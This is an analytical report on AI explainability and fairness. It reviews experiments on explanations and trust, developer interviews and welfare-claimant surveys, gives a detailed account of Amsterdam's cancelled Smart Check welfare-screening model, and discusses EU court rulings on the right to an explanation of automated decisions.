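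Truss and colleagues also did not test whether the participants actually understood the models better. The increase in trust was closely associated with the increase in perceived understanding, but they accept that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information about the AI sometimes produced about as much trust as real ones.

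The language model was also instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text about the circuit boards cited the inspectors' better results. Some participants may have trusted the prediction more because they had read about good performance. That is arguably a better reason for trust than a fluent description of a chart, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish trust, which they define as psychological confidence, from reliance, which they define as practical dependence on a system because its outputs are consistent and can be verified, whether or not anyone understands how it works. They therefore want experts to verify and certify the performance of AI systems, in place of post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust. For a bank, this would mean testing the model thoroughly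 before any officer uses it. However, such testing would not tell a rejected applicant why the bank refused her, so it serves at most one of the purposes of explanation.

### Seeing unfair inputs

Explanations might still help with fairness if they show people that a model uses suspicious inputs. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants read 14 short biographies each and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

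The researchers trained two models, one on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They then chose 14 biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants received the same recommendations. Eight of the recommendations were correct. The other six followed stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw the job-related words highlighted and a third saw the gendered words highlighted.

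| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

People rated the model one point less fair when they saw it using gendered words, although its recommendations were the same. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, they also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than the group that saw job-related words. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. The small differences in accuracy could be chance, and all three groups were about as accurate as someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have been right 57% of the time.

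The gap between women and men halved because the distribution of errors changed. Highlighting gendered words made participants more willing to call a woman a professor, whatever her actual job. They recognised more of the women professors but also mistook more men professors for teachers. Highlighting job-related words had the opposite effect. The model seemed reasonable, participants overrode fewer of its stereotyped recommendations about men, and the gaps widened.

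Low fidelity can't explain these results, because both models were simple and the highlighted words accurately reflected how they worked. Knowing that a model used a suspicious input does not tell anyone which of its outputs are wrong. Suppose the bank's explanation shows that postcode counted against a blue applicant. If an officer responds by approving more blue applicants, some of them would repay and others would default. This might bring the groups' refusal rates or false positive rates closer together, which someone who cares mainly about those rates could reasonably welcome, but it does not mean the officer has learned to spot the model's mistakes.

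Perceived fairness was also a poor guide to the quality of people's corrections. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The group with the lowest ratings made more correct overrides but also more incorrect ones. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who had often disagreed with the AI may have judged it unfair as a result.

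Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people became more accepting of sensitive inputs after learning that these inputs made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates. A list of influential inputs doesn't show whether an input has either effect, so an officer who sees that the model used sex as an input will probably object, even if leaving it out would make the model treat women worse.

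### Showing people the size of the bias

An alternative is to show people how biased a model is overall. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole to invented candidates. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers measured fairness by how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The average gap fell at each stage, and they concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

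The different numbers of cases make this result doubtful. With 8 cases, a person judges four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake changes the gap by 25 percentage points, compared with about 6 when there are 32 cases. Even an unbiased person would therefore appear to become fairer. The bottom row of the table gives the average gap expected by chance from someone who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout.

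| | Alone (8 cases) | AI advice (16 cases) | AI advice and chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance with no bias | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would produce a decline about as large as the reported one. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of cases had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. The charts may still have helped, but the experiment can't show this unless someone reanalyses the data with equal numbers of cases.

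The charts also gave participants nothing useful to act on, because a random number generator produced the bias figures and the AI's advice was right exactly half the time. This design let the researchers control what people saw, but it makes the study a poor test of charts that describe a real model. Participants found the system harder to use with the charts, and its average usability score fell from 73 to 65 out of 100. Such charts would have to clearly improve decisions to justify this loss of usability.

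### What developers do when principles conflict

Interviews can reveal which conflicts come up in ordinary work, whereas experiments test choices that researchers have set up. In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Before each interview, they sent the participant a summary of Australia's eight AI principles. In the interview, they asked about the three or four most relevant to that person's work. Several members of the research team later compiled the catalogue of ten interactions described earlier.

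Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy in 17. Fairness came up in 10 and contestability in 8. This partly reflects the agency's work, since some of its systems deal with ecosystems or drones and make no decisions about individuals. The participants described several conflicts:

| Conflict | What participants described | How they dealt with it | Who had a say |
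|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and explainability | An opaque model performed slightly better | Chose the explainable model | The project team |
| Privacy and accuracy | Removing personal details or adding noise could make models less useful | Used synthetic or less sensitive data, or worked on the client's own servers | Data owners, clients and ethics committees |
| Privacy and accountability | Finding the cause of a failure might require data that partners wanted to keep private | No settled method | The partners who held the data |
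| Reliability and fairness | A medical model was easier to build with data from one ethnic group | Built it for that group and checked later whether it suited others | The project team |
| Transparency and commercial interests | Publishing code cost money and reduced its commercial value | Negotiated publication terms at the start, or did not publish | The agency and its clients |

Developers often avoided a conflict instead of weighing the two sides. One participant said their team had deliberately used data that raised no privacy concerns because sensitive data were so difficult to work with. Restrictions on data could also stop a project before it began. A study of finished systems alone would miss such cases and would probably underestimate how much privacy requirements had limited developers' work.

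Commercial and practical power settled many of the other conflicts. Partners could withhold their data unless they got strong privacy protection, and one participant remarked that it didn't matter whether a partner's worry was correct. People whom a model might misjudge had no comparable way to insist on fairness. The main exception was work with Indigenous communities, who helped design some systems and expected to benefit from the process as well as the result. One participant who had worked with them questioned the assumption that openness is the only route to an ethical outcome, because giving others access to data can conflict with a community's ownership of that data.

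In one project, the team built a system to make recommendations by criteria it had agreed with the client, but the client then used other criteria instead. Participants disagreed about who was responsible for what happened after delivery. One held the creators of a technology as responsible as the people who decide how to use it, while another said the team could not control whether a system still worked in ten years.

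Participants defined fairness in different ways, including as diverse training data, the absence of discrimination, and a fair distribution of costs and benefits. One said that lending decisions, for example, must be the same whatever population an applicant belongs to, which could mean the same cut-off, refusal rate or false positive rate for each population. Sanderson and colleagues recommend that the project team, clients and other stakeholders discuss the definition of fairness at the start.

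The interviews are good evidence that these conflicts occur in practice and affect what people build. They don't show how common the conflicts are, because the participants were volunteers or recommended by colleagues, and all of them worked at one research agency. The reports of lost accuracy also included no figures. Commercial lenders face different pressures and might well settle the same conflicts differently.

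### What welfare claimants and other citizens would accept

The people subject to decisions had little part in the choices the developers described. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, many of them claiming benefits. The survey asked whether people would accept an AI system that decided on applications faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people.

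The first survey sampled 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants compared public servants, who took eight weeks, with an AI that was one to six weeks faster and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error rate from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

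Among Americans who answered for themselves, a decision one week faster offset about 2.4 percentage points of additional false rejections. In the second survey, of 1,462 people in the UK, one week offset about 5 points. This difference may reflect the length of the wait rather than greater British tolerance of errors. Public servants took four weeks in the British survey, compared with eight in the American one, so in both cases a 1% shorter wait offset about 0.2 points of accuracy.

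These rates describe how people weighed speed against accuracy in their ratings, which is different from consent. Many people who would give up some accuracy for speed still preferred a public servant. When the AI in the British survey was as fast and accurate as public servants, the average rating was 45.4, slightly in favor of public servants. At the American rate, everyone would get a decision a week sooner, but 2,400 more of every 100,000 eligible applicants would be wrongly rejected.

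Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the American survey and 5.7 in the British one. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and many claimants were more favourable to AI than many non-claimants. It still matters for policy, because a government that used the overall average would mostly be following people who would never wait for the money or lose it. In the American sample, where about a fifth of the people were claimants, the overall average is within about 1 point of the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points from the claimants'.

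A third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems, with no option to reject AI altogether. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants, while the two groups weighed accuracy similarly. This is somewhat surprising, since claimants are the ones who have to wait. One possible reason is that a wrongful rejection can harm a claimant far more than waiting an extra week, but the survey did not test this.

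The surveys suggest that officials can't reliably allow for such differences by imagining themselves in a claimant's position. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the first survey and 4.2 in the second, even though the second paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits in the past or knowing current claimants made no detectable difference. Claimants in the British survey predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly.

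### A right of appeal

Some participants in the British survey read that a person whose claim the AI unfairly rejected could appeal to a human. A check confirmed that they believed this, but the information did not significantly change how they traded speed against accuracy (p = 0.21). *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release about the research, says the information slightly increased trust in AI. An earlier version of the paper, *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), also reports a small effect, but its question was whether people's trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced some public servants with the AI.

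This is weak evidence against a right of appeal, because an appeal is valuable mainly for correcting mistakes. A good appeals process may make a system more trustworthy even if people don't trust it more. The survey suggests, though, that a government can't expect to win over sceptical claimants just by announcing such a right. Someone who needs money this month may not be reassured by the chance to get it back later, and respondents can't tell from a sentence in a survey how quick or fair the appeal would be.

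Among both claimants and non-claimants, reported trust in the government followed changes in the AI's error rate more closely than changes in its speed. Dong and colleagues note that distrust of one agency's AI can spread to the AI of other agencies. If so, the harm from an inaccurate welfare system could extend beyond the people it wrongly rejects.

### Where the studies disagree

Some developers in the CSIRO study treated the ability to overrule a system as a way to make it contestable. In one medical project, clinicians could send a patient for further review even if the system had not flagged that patient as high-risk. The volunteers in the experiments could also overrule the AI, but explanations did not make them better at choosing when to do it. Both findings could be right, since a clinician has training and information about the patient that an online volunteer lacks. To find out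 which group its loan officers resemble, a bank would have to test them on recommendations that include known mistakes.

The findings on accuracy also conflict. A CSIRO participant recalled a first meeting at which none of the stakeholders asked how well an algorithm predicted, because they wanted to see the risk profiles behind its scores. In the welfare surveys, accuracy strongly affected people's answers. But those surveys gave people figures for speed and errors and no information about explanations, so they were unlikely to show whether people cared about anything else. None of the researchers asked participants how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation they could use.

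Surveys also restrict people to the options researchers offer. A claimant could rate an AI that was two weeks faster and made 10% more false rejections, but could not say that the government should first simplify the application form, or that it should not build the system. A standing body such as Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients can raise such objections, though its few members may not represent all claimants.

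## A deployed system: Amsterdam's welfare screening

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for staff to investigate. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias and asked welfare recipients what they thought, then cancelled it after a short pilot. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, which examined them with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

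### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Applicants may have to wait for their money in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

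Officials knew how much harm such a system could do. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after a flag. One employee checked whether the case needed investigating, another investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. These steps could stop a wrongful rejection, but any applicant who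 reached the second step was still investigated.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the method, gives its general form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is the same starting value for everyone, and each f is a curve that converts one input, such as assets, into a contribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the left side is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs that matter in combination.

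The training procedure learns the curves a little at a time:

1. It starts with the same prediction for everyone and calculates the errors.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to those errors using only one input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the model.
3. It recalculates the errors, does the same with the next input, and goes through all the inputs again and again.
4. At the end, it adds up all the trees for each input, which gives one curve per input.

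Because each correction is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. The developer can also repeat the whole procedure on random subsets of the data to see how much each curve varies, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes.

For an invented applicant, the starting value is 0, previous benefits add 0.5, assets subtract 0.3 and the number of addresses adds 0.2. The total of 0.4 converts to a score of 0.60, so the model flags her. Without the contribution from her addresses, her score would be 0.55, just below the cut-off. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact, because the model calculates the score from these same contributions.

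The city may have lost little accuracy by choosing this method. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular opaque method. Lighthouse compared Smart Check with caseworkers, not with an opaque model, so its audit can't show whether the same was true in Amsterdam.

### Advice and objections

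The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. But in March 2022 the group advised the city to stop the project.

The council's reasons covered several of the requirements. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud, and objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so 3% is not the base rate for everything it was meant to detect.

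The developers removed age and some other inputs in response, but continued the project. The project manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea, partly because of its members' emotions about the benefits system. He may be right, but the council had objected to the project itself, which changing the inputs could not address. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

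### The first model

Lighthouse published four fairness measures for the first version of the model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The other rows of the table are calculated from those four.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
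| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Implied share not worth investigating | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied share of investigation-worthy cases that the model caught | 59% | 44% |

The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, who made up 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. Those not worth investigating were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of the group. The other 59.7% were worth investigating, which is the group's base rate.

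Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so both groups had grounds to complain. The difference in base rates largely explains this pattern. The identity that links the error rates includes the term p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. This term is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. If the model had produced the same false discovery rate for both groups and caught the same share of the cases worth investigating in each, the false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual ratio of 1.70.

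Suppose the city had instead equalised the error rates, so that in each group the model wrongly flagged 35% of people not worth investigating and correctly flagged 52% of those who were. Then 31% of its flags for non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 43% for Dutch applicants, a wider gap than before.

The base rates are doubtful. They depend on a label, "investigation-worthy", that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had wrongly applied the label to one in six of the non-Dutch cases that received it, the true non-Dutch base rate would have been about 50%, close to the Dutch rate. The rates also don't describe Amsterdam's welfare population. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries.

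### The city's definition of fairness

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It argued that equal false discovery rates concern the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

This criterion has a practical advantage that the city doesn't seem to have mentioned. Calculating it requires only the number of people in each group and which flags were wrong, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the city never investigated had made mistakes.

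However, a model can meet this criterion and still flag innocent people in one group more often than those in another. The share of a group wrongly flagged equals its false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is not worth investigating. With the base rates above, a model that wrongly flagged 15% of each group would meet the city's definition exactly. But its false positive rate would be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, because the non-Dutch group has a smaller share of innocent people. Innocent non-Dutch applicants might therefore consider the model unfair.

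The first model failed the city's test, which used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model did not use nationality, so other inputs must have carried some of the same information. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

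The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, a step the Pulitzer Center story describes as rare. They had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people. Lighthouse judged the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training record counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases not worth investigating.

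An invented dataset shows why reweighting can work even though the model never sees nationality. In it, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled worth investigating. The developer multiplies the weight of each of the 40 by 1.25 and each of the 60 by about 0.83, so that both sets count as 50 records, and adjusts the remaining records so that they also count as 50 in each group. Nationality then has no overall connection with the label. If non-Western applicants tend to have more registered addresses, the model no longer gains by using addresses to guess nationality, but it can still use them if they help predict the label within each group.

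In the earlier applications, the weights brought the rates of wrongful flags for Western and non-Western applicants almost level, as Amsterdam had intended. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men remained because the city had tried to correct only for nationality.

However, reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased that gap too. The city did not notice the increase for parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. It is unclear why reweighting disadvantaged parents, but changing the weights can alter all the curves in the model, so it can affect groups that the developer was not considering.

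Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a related concern that a model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He warned that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

According to Lighthouse, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, though the city's own pages give April as the start. The reweighted model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

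The errors now fell more heavily on the groups that the first model had favoured. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation, although the city had built it to flag fewer. The chance that an investigation would find something barely changed.

Lighthouse suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags. A model trained on data in which half the cases are worth investigating will score new applicants as if about half of them were too. If the true share were 7% and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that would not necessarily have fixed the reversal between groups.

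Nobody has convincingly explained the reversal. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for the people who applied that summer, but the city had made no correction for sex, and that gap reversed too. The employees who judged which flags were wrong may also have applied the label differently. The reversal could also be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women compared with 120 men. If there were no real difference between the sexes, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twelve.

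The city's summary, published on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable than the journalists' account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The conclusion about bias is reasonable given the small numbers. The claim of better performance is harder to accept because the page gives no figures for it, while Lighthouse worked from counts that the city had supplied. Lighthouse also notes that the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

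In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning had wanted to test it for about another year. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His complaint is partly justified, because the city held the model to a standard it had not applied to its staff. But this doesn't mean the city should have kept the model, which had similar biases in the pilot and led to more investigations.

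### Must every gain have a cost?

In explaining these results, Lighthouse writes that if base rates differ, reducing bias in false positive rates will "invariably" increase bias in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. This overstates the impossibility theorem, which shows that an imperfect model generally can't make all the gaps zero but doesn't rule out making all of them smaller.

Amsterdam's own figures can be used to show this. Keep the base rates of 59.7% and 47.0%, and imagine a much better model that catches 90% of the cases worth investigating in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

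| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Imagined better model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 0 points |
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 10.2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |

Every gap has shrunk, though two remain. The trade-off that Lighthouse observed is common when a model gets no better at telling cases apart. If the city lowers the scores of non-Dutch applicants, the flags just above the cut-off disappear first, and those are the most likely to be wrong. The remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants are then right more often, so their false discovery rate, already lower than that of Dutch applicants, falls further. This trade-off is a reason to look for better data or a better model, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding one.

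No theorem requires parents to be harmed when migrants benefit, though Lighthouse also describes the harm to parents as part of an unavoidable trade-off. The harm occurred with this model and these weights, and a developer who had measured the effect on parents could have tried to prevent it.

### What explainability achieved

The model's simple form made it easier for outsiders to examine. The journalists could invent a welfare applicant and see how each characteristic changed the score. The Participation Council could discuss particular inputs and get some removed, which would have been harder if the city could not describe what the model used.

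However, much of this openness came from the city's conduct. It answered a public records request immediately, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Outsiders need access to examine even an explainable model, and with access they can also test an opaque one.

Explainability didn't prevent the reversal or make it predictable. The 15 curves show how the model turns an application into a score, but not who will apply next summer, whether investigators will find anything, or how the mistakes will be divided between men and women. The journalists and the city found the biases by counting errors in each group, which they could have done with any model. This fits the experiments in which people who saw an accurate explanation of a model were no better at spotting its mistakes.

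Published information about a system can also go out of date. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city wrote this claim for the pilot, and the pilot's results contradict it.

### What privacy law kept from the auditors

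To check a model's errors, an auditor needs to know what happened to the people it scored. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, barred the city from sharing these people's records. By agreement, Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and gave Lighthouse only the totals.

This protected the applicants and still produced most of the figures above, so privacy and scrutiny were partly compatible. But the totals covered only one characteristic at a time, such as sex or citizenship, so they can't be used to check de Zwart's concern that the model treated migrant women worse than both migrant men and Dutch women.

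Lighthouse also had to trust the city's numbers. It acknowledges that officials could have supplied wrong or invented ones, though it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own analysis. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were the same.

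### How far the case generalises

Few cases are comparable to Smart Check. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still rare. Smart Check itself has only a few months of live results. Amsterdam was also more careful than most. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

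The failure of one careful attempt doesn't prove that fair welfare screening is impossible. Smart Check had particular weaknesses, including a subjective label and training data that differed greatly from the population it would score. A system with clearer outcomes and a longer trial might do better. The case does show that a model can pass a fairness test on past applications and fail the same test on new ones, so a city has to keep measuring fairness after launch. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch study of such tests, recommends active monitoring and concludes that fairness measures alone can neither demonstrate nor prevent discrimination.

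People in the Netherlands still disagree about whether to try again. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by public bodies and says they should stop using it now (van Trigt, 2026). De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by that model might lead to an unnecessary letter about benefits, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary investigation.

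## What courts and legislators decided when the requirements collided

In Amsterdam, data protection law kept applicants' records from the journalists who were testing for bias. European courts and legislators have dealt with several such conflicts. They have decided in some detail how much a company must explain when it regards its model as a trade secret, and when an organisation may use sensitive data to look for bias, but they have mostly left open which kind of fairness a system must achieve.

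### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

CK relied on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. They can generally also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

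The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company replied that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit was very good, although the real assessment had led to her refusal. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against the company, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had said enough. CK challenged this before a Vienna court, which had to determine exactly what information the company had to give her.

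An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information. The list could have exposed other people's personal data, so the case involved privacy as well as secrecy.

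The Court of Justice instead held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She has to be able to understand the explanation, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and the complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the real assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

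The judgment doesn't require companies to use interpretable models, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out post-hoc explanations with poor fidelity. If a bank's model relied on postcode and the bank's letter gives employment history as the reason, the letter describes a principle that the model did not apply.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The court held that a country can't decide the outcome of every such case in advance, and that the competing interests must be balanced case by case. A company that wants to withhold information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The result should not be a refusal to tell the person anything.

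This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, because someone other than the company decides whether the secret is real and how much protection it needs. It is also slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court ruling and the judgment, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract for that long.

### Three rights to an explanation

The GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but the EU Court of Justice reads this broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, it held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender does. A bank whose loan officers make their own decisions may still fall outside the rule. An applicant's claim to an explanation under the GDPR therefore weakens as the bank gives its staff more authority, which human-centred development recommends.

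Two newer rules narrow this gap. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about the three rights, notes that the right in the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires only that automated processing be "involved". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the third right, which is in the AI Act.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
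|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (applies from 20 November 2026) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review |
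| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The Court of Justice linked explanation to the ability to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods can't provide good enough grounds for overturning a decision.

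They first define a wrong decision. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds a threshold τ. It should lend to an applicant with true data x if p(x) > τ, where p is the real probability of repayment. It actually lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate of that probability and x̃ is the data on file. The decision can therefore be wrong because the model or the data on file is inaccurate.

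Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan if her debts had been €50 lower. She may reasonably think that two such similar people should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than her rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that such a conflict reveals an error somewhere near the applicant, but not necessarily in her own case. LIME reveals even less. If it indicates that a higher income lowers the score, some nearby estimate may be inaccurate without any decision being wrong.

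These arguments also assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, but a bank has a good reason to treat an applicant aged 17 differently from one aged 18, even if they are otherwise similar.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would help more:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant.
- The data on file are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision.
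- The model left out a relevant fact, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. The case is strongest for wrong data, because the Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that people have a right to check their data. The right to give one's point of view arguably covers facts that the model left out. The judgment offers much less support for a right to know what other models would have decided, and the bank would have to pay to train and check those models.

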